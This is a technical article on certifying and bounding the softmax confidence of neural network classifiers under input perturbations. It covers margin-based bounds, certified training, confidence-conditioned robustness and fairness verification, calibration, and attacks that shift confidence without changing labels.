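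The lowest confidence for the ship anywhere in the box is between 10 and 22.21 percent. The lower bound follows from the label guarantee, and the upper bound is the confidence on the altered image. These photographs show that confidence can fall this far while the label stays the same. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because Afzal and colleagues chose them as illustrations.

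### Using all the margins

The lower bound from the smallest margin treats every competitor as if it were as close as the closest one. A verifier that has computed a separate minimum m_j for each competitor can do better. At every input in the set, the margin over j is at least m_j, so its exponential term is at most exp(−m_j). Adding up these limits gives

p_y ≥ 1 / (1 + the sum over all j ≠ y of exp(−m_j))

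If the minimum margins for two competitors are 1 and 4, the confidence is at least 0.72. The smallest margin alone guarantees only 0.58. The improvement is larger when there are many classes and few close competitors. For example, if one of 999 competitors has a minimum margin of 2 and the rest have minimums of 10, the smallest margin alone gives the lower bound of 0.007 in the table, but all the margins together give 0.85.

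The confidence bound remains valid if each m_j is only a lower bound on the true minimum. However, a verifier that only certifies the label can stop as soon as every m_j is positive. These values may be far below the true minimums, which would make the confidence bound needlessly low.

Even exact minimums can give a loose result, because different competitors may come closest at different inputs. Suppose h ranges from −1 to 1 and the logits are

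z_y = 0, z_a = 3h − 4, z_b = −3h − 4

The margin over a is smallest at h = 1 and the margin over b is smallest at h = −1, and both minimums are 1. Combining these minimums gives a lower bound of 0.58 on the confidence. At h = 1, however, the margins are 1 and 7, so the actual confidence is 0.73. By symmetry it is also 0.73 at h = −1, and it is higher everywhere in between. Minimizing each margin separately is exact for certifying the label, but it can underestimate the lowest confidence, because confidence depends on all the margins at the same input.

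Splitting the perturbation set into parts tightens the bound. For h from 0 to 1, the minimum margins are 1 and 4, so the bound is 0.72. The other half gives the same bound, so the guarantee for the whole set is also 0.72, close to the true minimum of 0.73. With more classes, the gap can be wider. If each of nine competitors comes within 1 of y's logit at a different input, where the other eight are far behind, the bound without splitting is 0.23, while the true minimum is still about 0.73.

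Upper bounds on the margins give a mirror-image limit. If the margin over each competitor j never exceeds M_j, then

p_y ≤ 1 / (1 + the sum over all j ≠ y of exp(−M_j))

This limit applies at every input in the set. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* derives both inequalities and notes that the upper one is the same as a bound that Bitterwolf and colleagues published in 2020. They used that bound to verify and train detectors for inputs unlike the training data, on which a classifier should not be confident in any class.

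Both bounds need limits on the differences between logits, and here too separate limits on each logit give weaker results. In the earlier three-class example, z_1 = 2h + 1, z_2 = 2h and z_3 = 1.5 − h, with h from 0.2 to 1. Class 1's margin over class 2 is always 1, and its margin over class 3 ranges from 0.1 to 2.5. Its confidence therefore lies between 0.44, which the network attains at h = 0.2, and 0.69, which it attains at h = 1. Separate intervals for the three logits give only 0.27 to 0.86, and the lower bound of 0.27 is weaker than the 1/3 that follows from the label certificate alone.

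### How softmax returns in training

Cross-entropy, the loss −ln p_y, is large when the confidence in the correct class is low. A lower bound on confidence is therefore also an upper bound on this loss. When y is the correct class,

largest cross-entropy on the set ≤ ln(1 + the sum over all j ≠ y of exp(−m_j))

Wong and Kolter proved this bound, for any lower bounds m_j on the margins, in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017). Adding the same constant to every logit leaves cross-entropy unchanged, so y's logit can be set to 0, which makes each competitor's logit the negative of its margin. Cross-entropy rises with each competitor's logit, so replacing every margin with its lower bound cannot lower the loss. The bound is therefore the cross-entropy of a vector of worst-case logits, even if no single input produces that vector.

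They then train the network to minimize this bound. Softmax is useful here because the cross-entropy bound changes smoothly with the margin bounds and keeps falling as they grow. The number of certified images is a poor training target because a tiny change to the weights usually leaves it the same, so it doesn't indicate how to adjust them.

The value of the bound sometimes determines whether the label is certified. If the bound is below ln 2, or about 0.69, the sum of exponentials is below 1, so each m_j is positive and the label is certified. If it is above ln K, at least one m_j is negative and the certificate fails. Between these values, either outcome is possible. For example, with ten classes and every m_j equal to 0.1, the bound is 2.21 and the label is certified. The two thresholds correspond to guaranteed confidences of 1/2 and 1/K.

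De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, notes that computing the exact worst-case loss is as hard as computing the exact minimum margins, so training relies on approximating it from below or above. Training only on a lower bound, the loss at an input found by an attack, produces networks that resist attacks but are hard to certify. Training only on an upper bound produces networks that are easy to certify but less accurate on ordinary images. Interval bounds are the loosest upper bounds but have worked best for training, which De Palma attributes to their relative smoothness and continuity.

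The most successful recent methods combine attacks with interval bounds. One of them, CC-IBP, takes a weighted average of the margins at the attacked input and their interval lower bounds, then applies cross-entropy. If the margins under attack are 2 and 5 and the lower bounds are −1 and 3, the true worst-case loss lies between 0.13 and 1.33. With equal weights, the averaged margins are 0.5 and 4, and the training loss is 0.49. The training loss is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so researchers still have to run a verifier on the trained network.

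Temperature cannot change a finished certificate, but it does affect this kind of training. At a two-class margin of 2, cross-entropy is 0.13 for T = 1 and 0.60 for T = 10, so widening the margin can still reduce the loss substantially at the higher temperature. *Lipschitz Thinking* reports that, for networks with a limited Lipschitz constant, a higher temperature in the loss improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Some losses also subtract a fixed offset from the correct class's logit, which must then exceed every other logit by more than that offset to remain the largest. Another loss, called logit annealing, reduces the reward for images whose margins already comfortably exceed the target, so training focuses more on images close to a decision boundary.

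## How can a claim about confidence itself be verified?

With two classes, a confidence threshold is another margin inequality. Class y has a probability of at least τ exactly when

z_y − z_j ≥ ln(τ / (1 − τ))

A verifier only has to replace the 0 in the label claim with this constant, which is 1.39 for τ = 0.8. With more classes, every competitor's logit affects the probability. Rearranging the formula for p_y in terms of the margins and taking logarithms turns p_y ≥ τ into

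ln(the sum over all j ≠ y of exp(z_j − z_y)) ≤ ln((1 − τ) / τ)

The left-hand side is the log-sum-exp of the differences z_j − z_y, a smooth upper bound on their maximum. The condition still contains exponentials, so a verifier for piecewise-linear networks cannot use it directly.

### Finding high confidence and ruling out low confidence

Log-sum-exp is convex, meaning its value halfway between two points is never above the average of its values at those points. The logit vectors that give class y a confidence of at least τ therefore form a convex set. If two vectors meet this threshold, so does every vector on the straight line between them.

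The logit vectors that miss the confidence threshold do not form a convex set, because a point between two of them can meet the threshold. With three classes and a threshold of 0.8, (0, −1, −9) and (0, −9, −1) both miss because they give the first class a confidence of 0.73. Their midpoint, (0, −5, −5), gives it a confidence of 0.99.

Suppose a verifier looks for an altered image that the network labels "deer" with at least 80 percent confidence. Once it fixes each ReLU as active or inactive, the logits are linear in the input and the confidence threshold is a convex constraint. Standard methods can then find the highest confidence in "deer" to any desired accuracy.

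Proving that the confidence in "horse" never falls below 80 percent is harder, because the verifier has to find the lowest confidence, which means maximizing a convex function. The maximum of a convex function over a region with flat sides occurs at a corner, and a box with 3,072 dimensions has 2^3072 corners, too many to check one by one.

### Does the exponential rule out exact answers?

Isac and colleagues linked the verification of networks with sigmoid and similar activations to Tarski's open question of whether the theory of the real numbers with exponentiation is decidable. Their theorem does not imply that checking a confidence threshold is undecidable, because the answer to Tarski's question may be yes and because the theorem covers networks that can feed exponentials into further layers. A ReLU network with a final softmax applies exponentials only once, and some confidence claims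 about such networks are decidable.

One claim about confidence is that p_y is at least τ everywhere in a box, where τ, the network's weights and the limits of the box are all rational. The ReLU modes divide the box into finitely many regions, and the network is linear on each. The lowest confidence in a region occurs at a corner. Each corner has rational coordinates, so its margins m_j are also rational. The claim is true exactly when the sum of exp(−m_j) at every corner is at most the rational number (1 − τ)/τ.

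By the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem, a result about exponentials, these two numbers can be equal only if every margin is zero. A program can check that case directly. In every other case, it can compute digits until it finds which number is larger. This procedure always ends, but there are too many corners for it to be practical.

The highest confidence in a region can occur away from the corners, at a point with irrational coordinates, so this argument doesn't show how a program could recognize that it equals τ exactly. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, face a similar difficulty when they compare two networks on inputs where one of them is confident. They prove that finding a counterexample is NP-hard. They also prove that the version without confidence is in NP, but that proof does not carry over to softmax.

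### Two margin tests around a curved boundary

Practical verifiers avoid the exponentials by testing the smallest margin. With three classes and τ = 0.8, the confident region contains all pairs of margins for which

exp(−m_1) + exp(−m_2) ≤ 1/4

The region's boundary is a curve on a graph of m_1 against m_2. The region lies inside the quadrant where both margins are at least ln 4 (about 1.39) and contains the quadrant where both are at least ln 8 (about 2.08). In general, with K classes, confidence of at least τ requires every margin to be at least ln(τ/(1 − τ)), and it is guaranteed if every margin is at least ln(K − 1) + ln(τ/(1 − τ)). For ten classes and 80 percent confidence, these thresholds are ln 4 (about 1.39) and ln 36 (about 3.58).

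In the first test, Afzal and colleagues prove that the confidence is below τ by showing that the margin is below the lower limit. In the second, they prove that the confidence is above τ by showing that the margin is above the upper limit. Certifying 80 percent confidence with ten classes therefore requires a margin of 3.58, although 1.39 can be enough to reach that confidence when only one competitor is close.

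Both tests have a limited error. If the first test fails, the confidence may be as low as 0.31, and if the second fails, it may be as high as 0.97. Proofs based on the tests are valid, but a counterexample to a test may not be a counterexample to the confidence claim. A user can check by running the network on that counterexample and computing softmax.

Because log-sum-exp is convex, its tangents can tighten the first test. Suppose a solver looks for an input with at least 80 percent confidence and returns one where all nine margins are 1.5. This input passes the test, but its confidence is only 33 percent. The tangent at that point shows that every input with at least 80 percent confidence has an average margin of at least 3.58. Adding this linear condition excludes the false result but no true ones, and the solver can repeat the step as needed. This method does not work for the second test,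 because the inputs that miss a threshold do not form a convex set. The verifier has to split that problem into cases.

### Confident inputs across the whole input space

A local certificate covers one box. Global robustness would require that no two nearby inputs ever receive different labels, but a network that uses more than one label must change its prediction somewhere. Athavale and colleagues therefore restrict the requirement to confident inputs:

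if x and x′ are within the permitted distance and the confidence at x is above τ, then class(x) = class(x′)

The label may still change near a decision boundary, as long as the network's confidence is low there. A fairness claim can take the same form, with x and x′ describing people who differ in a sensitive attribute such as gender but are otherwise alike or nearly alike.

The claim involves two inputs, so Athavale and colleagues join two copies of the network into one larger network, a technique called self-composition. They give this network to the verifier Marabou, which searches for a pair of inputs that violates the claim. Since Marabou has no argmax operation, they run a separate query for each class.

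To express the confidence, they rewrite softmax as

p_y = sigmoid(z_y − the log-sum-exp of the other logits)

The log-sum-exp lies between the largest of the other logits and that value plus ln(K − 1). Replacing it with either limit leaves a sigmoid of a margin, which they approximate with 35 straight segments. If δ is the largest error of those segments, the approximate confidence is off by at most

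(K − 2) / (√(K − 1) + 1)² + 2δ

Without the δ term, the error bound is 0 for two classes, 0.17 for three, 0.33 for five and 0.5 for ten. Athavale and colleagues therefore limit the method to networks with two to five outputs. The bound is for the worst threshold at each K. With ten classes, that threshold is τ = 0.75, where the first margin test admits confidences as low as 0.25.

The published lower bound on softmax has a sign error. It adds ln(K − 1) to the margin instead of subtracting it. With three equal logits, for example, each class has a probability of 1/3, but the published formula gives a lower bound of 2/3. Subtracting ln 2 gives the correct 1/3. The error bound above already uses the correct sign, and Afzal and colleagues give the corrected formula.

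The experiments use small networks, with up to 50 neurons, that make predictions about people. On the German Credit data, which sorts loan applicants into good and bad risks, Marabou found counterexamples to global robustness at confidence thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness at thresholds above 0.75. A binary search located the 0.75 limit in 45 seconds. With two classes, a confidence threshold of 0.75 is equivalent to a logit margin of ln 3, or about 1.10.

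The hardest case was COMPAS, a dataset about a commercial tool that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. The claim was that a defendant's ethnicity does not affect a confident prediction by the three-output network. Marabou found a counterexample at a confidence threshold of 0.99 and proved the claim at 0.999 after 171 minutes. Athavale and colleagues then ran the real network on a counterexample and found a confidence of 0.969. They conclude that the network is fair above 0.999 and unfair below 0.969, with the range in between undecided.

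The proof at 0.999 is less secure than this suggests. According to the paper's theorem, certifying 0.999 requires a query at a lower threshold, reported as 0.828, to allow for the approximation error. But an input with a real confidence of 0.969 has an approximate confidence of at least about 0.93, so a query at 0.828 should have found it. The proof must therefore come from a query at a higher threshold, probably 0.999 itself, which the theorem doesn't cover.

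It may still hold because the implementation, as described, leaves out ln(K − 1) and so gives an upper bound on confidence. This is safe here because it includes every confident input. The only remaining error would come from the straight segments. That error can be up to 0.005, which is more than the distance from 0.999 to 1.

### Comparing a pruned network with the original

Developers often prune a trained network, removing weights to make it smaller or faster. They may then want proof that the new network gives the same labels as the old one. They usually can't prove this for every input, since pruning nearly always moves the decision boundary a little. Teuber and colleagues require matching labels only where the old network's confidence is at least τ. They argue that a developer who already relies on the old network can also rely on its confidence.

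VeryDiff, the tool by Teuber and colleagues, uses the first margin test. It treats the old network as confident in class k if k leads every other class by at least ln(τ/(1 − τ)). One set of linear inequalities replaces the 35 segments, and the test's error depends on the threshold. With ten classes, the lowest confidence the test accepts is 0.31 at τ = 0.8, 0.92 at τ = 0.99, and 0.991 at τ = 0.999. Teuber and colleagues prove that the test is always more precise than the approximation by Athavale and colleagues.

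The threshold also makes the two networks easier to compare. VeryDiff bounds the difference between their values layer by layer. If the weights are similar, this difference can stay small even where the bounds on each network alone are wide. Suppose VeryDiff shows that no margin changes by more than 2. At τ = 0.9, the old network's margins are at least 2.20, so the new network's are at least 0.20 and the label is the same. Without a threshold, the old margin could be 0.01, and a bound of 2 on the change would not guarantee the same label.

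For each pair of classes k and j, VeryDiff solves a linear program that maximizes the new network's z_j − z_k over the inputs where the old network is confident in k. If no maximum is positive, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the tool checks whether the result is a real counterexample. If it isn't, the tool splits the input region and tries again, though this does not guarantee an answer.

Teuber and colleagues report that VeryDiff certified 327 percent more confidence-based queries than α,β-CROWN. On pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, the median speedup was more than 300-fold. These gains come largely from VeryDiff's tracking of the difference between the two networks. α,β-CROWN is a general verifier that analyses the pair as one large network and doesn't use the similarity of their weights.

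### When several networks' probabilities are averaged

Margin tests are not enough for an ensemble that averages the probabilities of several networks, because each network has its own softmax denominator. A verifier needs to bound each network's probabilities and add up the bounds. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* provides such bounds as functions of the logits. The lower bounds are convex and the upper bounds are concave, so they can be used in optimization problems that solvers can handle.

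The paper compares two ways of building softmax from simpler functions. One computes the sum of exponentials and then its reciprocal, and the other computes the log-sum-exp and then an exponential. Suppose there are two classes and the margin is known to lie between −2 and 2. At a margin of 0, where the true probability is 0.5, the formulas give these bounds:

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
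|---|---|---|
| Constants from the ends of the range | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Earlier linear bounds | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| Sum and reciprocal | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Log-sum-exp | 0.32 | 0.67 |

The earlier linear upper bound is even looser here than the constant bound. The log-sum-exp upper bound is always at least as tight as the upper bound derived from the reciprocal. The paper proves that the log-sum-exp lower bound is also at least as tight only for two classes. With more classes, either method can give the tighter lower bound.

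In its main test of confidence, *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* takes ensembles of five networks and bounds the worst value each of two scores can reach when an attacker alters the image. The scores are the cross-entropy and the Brier score, which is the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer (1 for the true class and 0 for the rest).

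For 100 images of handwritten digits, the average cross-entropy without an attack was 0.105, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.90 for the true class. With changes of up to 4/256 per pixel, the best new bounds guarantee that the average stays below 0.690, which corresponds to a typical probability above 0.50. The earlier linear bounds guarantee that it stays below 0.726, which corresponds to a typical probability above 0.48.

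The improvement is therefore about 5 percent, and it raised the computing time from 10.9 to 92.4 seconds per image, although with a general-purpose solver not tuned for the task. The results for CIFAR-10 were similar, except that the reciprocal gave the better lower bound. All these figures are upper limits on the damage and include the error from replacing each ReLU with a linear relaxation, so the true worst case may be considerably milder.

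### A language for confidence claims

Afzal and colleagues define a small grammar that covers many such claims. Its basic statements are linear inequalities between logits and comparisons of a class's confidence with a threshold, and "and" and "or" combine them. They use it to express three properties of the perturbation set around an image x_0:

| Property | Requirement for every x in the set |
|---|---|
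| Relaxed robustness | The label is the same as at x_0, or the confidence at x is below τ |
| Strong robustness | If the confidence at x_0 is at least τ_1, the label stays the same and its confidence stays above τ_2 |
| Smoothness | The confidence in the original label stays within τ of its value at x_0 |

Relaxed robustness is weaker than a label certificate because it allows wrong labels given with low confidence. The classifier labels the altered horse photograph described earlier a "deer", but with only 24.13 percent confidence. The verifier proved that no image in that box receives a wrong label with 80 percent confidence or more. A counterexample would need a wrong class whose logit exceeds every other class's by at least 1.39, so the query has one alternative for each wrong class, each with nine margin requirements.

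Strong robustness is stricter than a label certificate. The ship photograph keeps its label, but its confidence can fall to 22.21 percent, so it fails strong robustness for τ_2 = 30 percent. One ordinary prediction gives the confidence at x_0, so the verifier only has to check the τ_2 threshold. It does this with the second margin test, which has the same form as a label query but compares each margin to a constant instead of 0.

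Smoothness requires the confidence at an input x to stay within τ of the confidence at the original input x_0. The two confidences have different softmax denominators, but the confidence at x_0 is a fixed number, so the requirement reduces to two thresholds on the confidence at x. If the confidence at x_0 is 70 percent and τ is 20 percentage points, the confidence at x must stay between 50 and 90 percent.

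However, the two margin tests can be impossible to pass together. For ten classes and a band from 50 to 90 percent, the first test requires the smallest margin to be below 2.197 and the second requires it to be above 2.197. With any narrower band around 70 percent, even the original image cannot pass both. In general, an input can pass both tests only if the odds at the top of the band, τ/(1 − τ), are more than K − 1 times the odds at the bottom.

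This affects the reported results on the MNIST digits. Afzal and colleagues found that almost 99 percent of these cases failed smoothness, and they describe the networks as highly unsmooth. But one of their example images has an original confidence of only 23.18 percent. With a band of 10 points on either side, the first test requires the smallest margin to be below −0.70, which is impossible for the top-ranked class. The original image would therefore count as a counterexample even though its confidence has not changed.

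Strong robustness has a milder version of the same problem. For ten classes and a threshold of 20 percent, the second test requires a margin of 0.81. An image classified with 23 percent confidence, which is above the threshold, passes only if the runner-up class has at most about 10 percent. Some of the failures that Afzal and colleagues report on MNIST may therefore be caused by the test rather than by a drop in confidence.

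### Turning "and" and "or" into layers

Confidence claims often combine alternatives with requirements. Afzal and colleagues append layers to the network to evaluate the whole formula, so the verifier only has to check one output.

Each requirement takes the form u ≤ 0, where u is a linear expression in the logits. The sum of max(0, u) over several requirements is zero exactly when all of them hold, which encodes "and". The sum is positive exactly when at least one u is positive, so it also encodes "or" over the conditions u > 0. Nesting the two causes a conflict, because an "and" layer outputs zero for true while an "or" layer needs a positive input for true. Subtracting each value from a constant before passing it on fixes this by turning small values into large ones and vice versa.

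These constants depend on a small tolerance η. With η = 0.2, the "and" of two requirements becomes

max(0, u_1 + 0.1) + max(0, u_2 + 0.1)

and counts as true if the result is at most 0.2. It accepts every case in which both requirements hold. It also accepts u_1 = 0.05 with u_2 = −0.1, although the first requirement fails by 0.05. Because the formula describes a counterexample, accepting too many cases can cause a false alarm but never a false proof. Afzal and colleagues set η to 0.0001 and prove that, for the kinds of formula they use, a false counterexample misses the requirements by at most 2η. They observed no such errors in their experiments.

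An earlier method, from *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023), has no tolerance. It first rewrites the formula as a single list of alternatives, each containing several requirements of the form v ≥ 0. It then takes the minimum of v within each alternative and the maximum of those minimums. The result is at least 0 exactly when the formula is true, and ReLU layers can compute both operations exactly. Rewriting the formula as a single list can make it exponentially longer. Nesting the minimums and maximums in the order of the original formula would avoid that growth.

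Boetius and Leue also add a small network before the classifier's input. For global robustness, this network takes a point and a displacement and produces two nearby inputs, each of which goes to its own copy of the classifier. The result is a single network whose input set is a box and whose output is one number. Verifiers that accept general network graphs, such as α,β-CROWN, can therefore check a claim about pairs of inputs without changes to their code.

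Afzal and colleagues report results on 8,870 benchmarks. Their appendix lists 458 combinations of a network and a local claim, so the 8,870 benchmarks evidently include the same cases under several properties and thresholds. On the MNIST networks, Marabou solved more cases with the appended layers than with a direct encoding of the formula, and α,β-CROWN with the layers did better still. Only the first comparison isolates the effect of the layers, because the second also involves a different verifier. Marabou ran out of memory on many of the larger networks, so there is no such comparison for them.

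Despite the layers, α,β-CROWN could handle a network with 138 million parameters, under perturbations that ranged from a single input value to all 150,528. Of 18 label claims for that network, it proved 6, refuted 1 and timed out on 11. The refuted case passed relaxed robustness at a threshold of 90 percent. The 11 cases that timed out still did so at every threshold.

Timeouts became rarer for the digits and CIFAR-10 as the threshold rose. To reach 95 percent confidence, a wrong class's logit must exceed every other logit by at least 2.94, and simple bounds can often rule that out without splitting into cases.

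### Guarantees that an unsure network gets for free

Most of these properties apply only where a network's confidence reaches a threshold, so a network that never reaches it satisfies them automatically. A developer can ensure this without retraining by setting the softmax temperature high enough. The network then satisfies relaxed robustness and the global property of Athavale and colleagues, even if an attacker can easily change its predictions.

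The MNIST networks' confidence was below 57 percent on every original image, while the lowest threshold that Afzal and colleagues used for relaxed robustness was 60 percent. A certificate at 80 percent therefore excludes only mistakes made with much higher confidence than the networks had on ordinary digits. For strong robustness, with τ_1 at 57.5 percent, every MNIST case was trivially safe. Afzal and colleagues counted such cases separately and repeated the test with lower thresholds.

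The traffic-sign networks, by contrast, had 100 percent confidence on every original image. At both the 60 and 98 percent thresholds, the verifier refuted 42 of 45 cases and timed out on the other 3. Raising the threshold did not make the property easier to satisfy, because their confidence was also high when they misclassified an image.

Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that a network with low confidence can be "vacuously safe", but argue that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway because its confidence does not match its accuracy. They add that reducing this mismatch is a separate field of research. Teuber and colleagues also refer to methods for training networks whose confidence is reliable.

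This reply covers accurate networks, but low confidence is appropriate when a task is hard and the network is often wrong. A guarantee that holds only above a high confidence threshold may then apply to very few inputs. The German Credit network is right 71 percent of the time, and its guarantee starts at a confidence of 0.75. Athavale and colleagues do not report what share of applicants exceeds that threshold.

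A robustness proof can be trivial in a different way when its confidence threshold is low. Athavale and colleagues prove global robustness above a confidence of 0.5 for two other networks, which predict income and bar exam results. Each network has two classes, so its confidence is always above 0.5 except at a tie, and a threshold at or near 0.5 excludes almost nothing. A network that gives nearly everyone the same label would easily satisfy the robustness property. The paper reports the accuracy of these networks, 77 and 94 percent, but not how often they predict each class.

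Reporting the share of test inputs that are both correct and above the threshold would expose most of these cases, much as certified accuracy does for label certificates. A verifier can also search for any input with a confidence of at least τ. If none exists, the guarantee applies to no input. This is the easier kind of search because it adds only a convex constraint.

Another option is to define confidence without softmax. VHAGaR (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2024), a verifier for global robustness, measures confidence by the smallest margin and looks for the lowest value above which no permitted perturbation changes the label. The condition stays piecewise linear, which avoids both the gap between two margin tests and the error that grows with the number of classes. A network with small margins can still pass trivially. The threshold is also harder to interpret, because one margin can correspond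 to a wide range of softmax confidences, and networks whose logits have different scales cannot share one threshold.

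## Does a label certificate make confidence scores trustworthy?

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For every level of confidence t, a share t of the predictions at that level should be correct:

P(prediction is correct | confidence = t) = t

Whether confidence scores are trustworthy depends on many inputs and their true labels. A label certificate covers one perturbation set, and its proof uses no true labels. Even certifying every test image therefore wouldn't show how often the network is right when its confidence is 80 percent.

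### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

ECE = the sum over all bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The Brier score needs no bins. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) use a version that considers only the predicted class. This version is the average of (c − p)², where p is the confidence and c is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

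Suppose a network makes ten predictions, five with a confidence of 0.7 and five with 0.9:

| Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 5 | 0.7 | 3/5 = 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 5 | 0.9 | 5/5 = 1.0 | 0.1 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.10. The Brier score is (3 × 0.3² + 2 × 0.7² + 5 × 0.1²) / 10 = 0.13.

The ECE does not distinguish the network's over-confidence in the lower bin from its under-confidence in the upper one. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) therefore also keeps the sign of each gap. Here the two gaps cancel, so the signed version is zero even though both bins are miscalibrated.

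### Certified but miscalibrated, calibrated but uncertified

Chuan Guo and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that larger and more accurate networks tend to be worse calibrated, as *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* (2022) notes. Their best-known remedy is temperature scaling. After training, a developer chooses the temperature T that minimizes cross-entropy on held-out labelled examples, then divides all logits by T. This division leaves every label certificate valid.

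For example, suppose a two-class network has a confidence of 0.9 on every input but is right on only 70 percent of them. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.20. A temperature of about 2.59 lowers the confidence to 0.7 and the ECE to zero. A temperature of 0.5 raises the confidence to 0.99 and the ECE to 0.29. The network has the same label certificates in all three cases.

A single temperature cannot correct every kind of miscalibration. It would not fix the ten predictions in the table, because one group is overconfident and the other is underconfident, and a single temperature moves all confidences in the same direction.

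A network can also be perfectly calibrated without any certificates. Suppose the inputs are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and the true label is class 1 with probability 0.8 at every even position and 0.2 at every odd one. A network that outputs exactly these probabilities is calibrated, but its predicted label alternates from one input to the next, so no input has a certificate for ε = 0.1.

Even a calibrated network with a label certificate may be of little use. The earlier classifier that answers "horse" to every input has a label certificate everywhere. If it always gives "horse" a probability of 0.19 and each of the nine other classes 0.09, and 19 percent of the images show horses, it is also calibrated, but it is wrong 81 percent of the time.

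In practice, robustness and calibration can still be correlated. *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2020) measures, for each input, how large a perturbation an attack needs to change the label. It found that easily attacked inputs are also badly calibrated, according to the summary in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022). A robustness measurement may therefore help predict where confidence is unreliable, but it does not provide a guarantee.

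### Attacks that change only the confidence

A system may use confidence scores to decide which cases to send to a person. An attacker can disrupt this decision without changing any predicted label. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) study four such attacks in *Calibration Attacks*. Each searches the perturbation set for an input with the same predicted label but a very different confidence.

The underconfidence attack brings the probability of the predicted class as close as possible to that of the runner-up, and the overconfidence attack pushes it toward 1. The maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence in correct predictions and raises it in wrong ones, so the attacker needs to know the true labels. The last attack aims for a random confidence on each input, which makes the results look less suspicious. A label certificate doesn't rule out any of these attacks, because they don't change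 the predicted label.

Obadinma and colleagues tested the attacks on a convolutional network, ResNet-50, and a Vision Transformer. The attacks in the table could only query the network and had no access to its weights. These are the ECE values for ResNet-50:

| Dataset | Accuracy | No attack | Underconfidence | Overconfidence | Maximum miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.540 | 0.124 | 0.606 |
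| Caltech-101 (objects) | 96.6% | 0.035 | 0.361 | 0.028 | 0.397 |
| German traffic signs | 97.2% | 0.019 | 0.396 | 0.029 | 0.419 |

On CIFAR-100, the underconfidence attack lowered the average confidence from 91.6 to 46.5 percent. The overconfidence attack raised it to 99.6 percent but had less effect on the ECE. If a network is right 88 percent of the time, its ECE is only about 0.12 even when it is completely confident in every prediction. On Caltech-101, the overconfidence attack slightly improved calibration because the network's average confidence, 93.6 percent, had been below its accuracy.

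The Vision Transformer was no safer. On CIFAR-100, the underconfidence attack raised its ECE from 0.064 to 0.572.

Temperature scaling did not protect ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 from the maximum miscalibration attack. It lowered the ECE to 0.034 on unaltered images, but the attack raised it to 0.643. Attacks on confidence were also hard to detect. One detector scored 100 at separating ordinary label-changing attacks from clean CIFAR-100 images, but only 70.5 for the underconfidence attack and 52.3 for the overconfidence attack, where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance.

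Emde and colleagues found similar effects on ImageNet with changes of at most 2/255. An attack that lowers the probability of the true class raised a ResNet-50's calibration error from 3.70 to 47.23 percent without changing any predicted label. They used bins with equal numbers of predictions, so these values are not directly comparable with those in the table.

### Certifying the confidence of a smoothed classifier

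Preventing such attacks requires limits on the confidence itself. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) provides them for randomized smoothing. The standard method, from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), bases its certified radius only on the labels predicted for noisy copies of the input, so a prediction with 51 percent confidence counts as much as one with 99 percent. Kumar and colleagues found that this radius correlates very little with confidence on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

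They average the softmax probabilities over the noisy copies instead. The lower limit behind the top-k certificates also holds for this average. If the average probability of a class is p, the noise has standard deviation σ, and the input moves by a Euclidean distance of at most R, the average remains at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ)

Suppose the probability is 0.9 on 60 percent of the noisy copies and 0.5 on the rest, so p = 0.74. With σ = 0.25 and R = 0.1, the formula guarantees an average of at least 0.60. The formula uses only the average, so its guarantee must also hold when the probability is 1 on some copies and 0 on others.

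Kumar and colleagues tighten the bound by using the whole distribution of probabilities. In the example, the probability is at least 0.5 on every copy and 0.4 higher on some. The share of copies with the higher probability can fall from 60 to about 44 percent, so the average is guaranteed to be at least 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.44, or about 0.68. In practice, they estimate the distribution from 100,000 noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with 99.9 percent probability.

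A developer has to choose the network's temperature before certifying, because the classifier averages probabilities, as soft voting does, and changing the temperature can change the predicted label. The guaranteed lower bound on confidence also does not mean that the confidence is justified. Kumar and colleagues state that their method provides no guarantee about calibration.

### From single inputs to calibration

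Emde and colleagues use limits on the confidence at each input to bound calibration on a whole test set. They assume that every input has a label certificate and that the classifier's confidence at that input stays between known lower and upper limits. An attacker then cannot turn a correct prediction into a wrong one, and can only move the confidences within their limits.

The Brier score is highest when the confidence in every correct prediction falls to l and the confidence in every wrong one rises to u. It then equals the average of (1 − l)² for correct predictions and u² for wrong ones. In the example with ten predictions, if each confidence can move by 0.05, the Brier score can rise from 0.13 to as much as 0.16.

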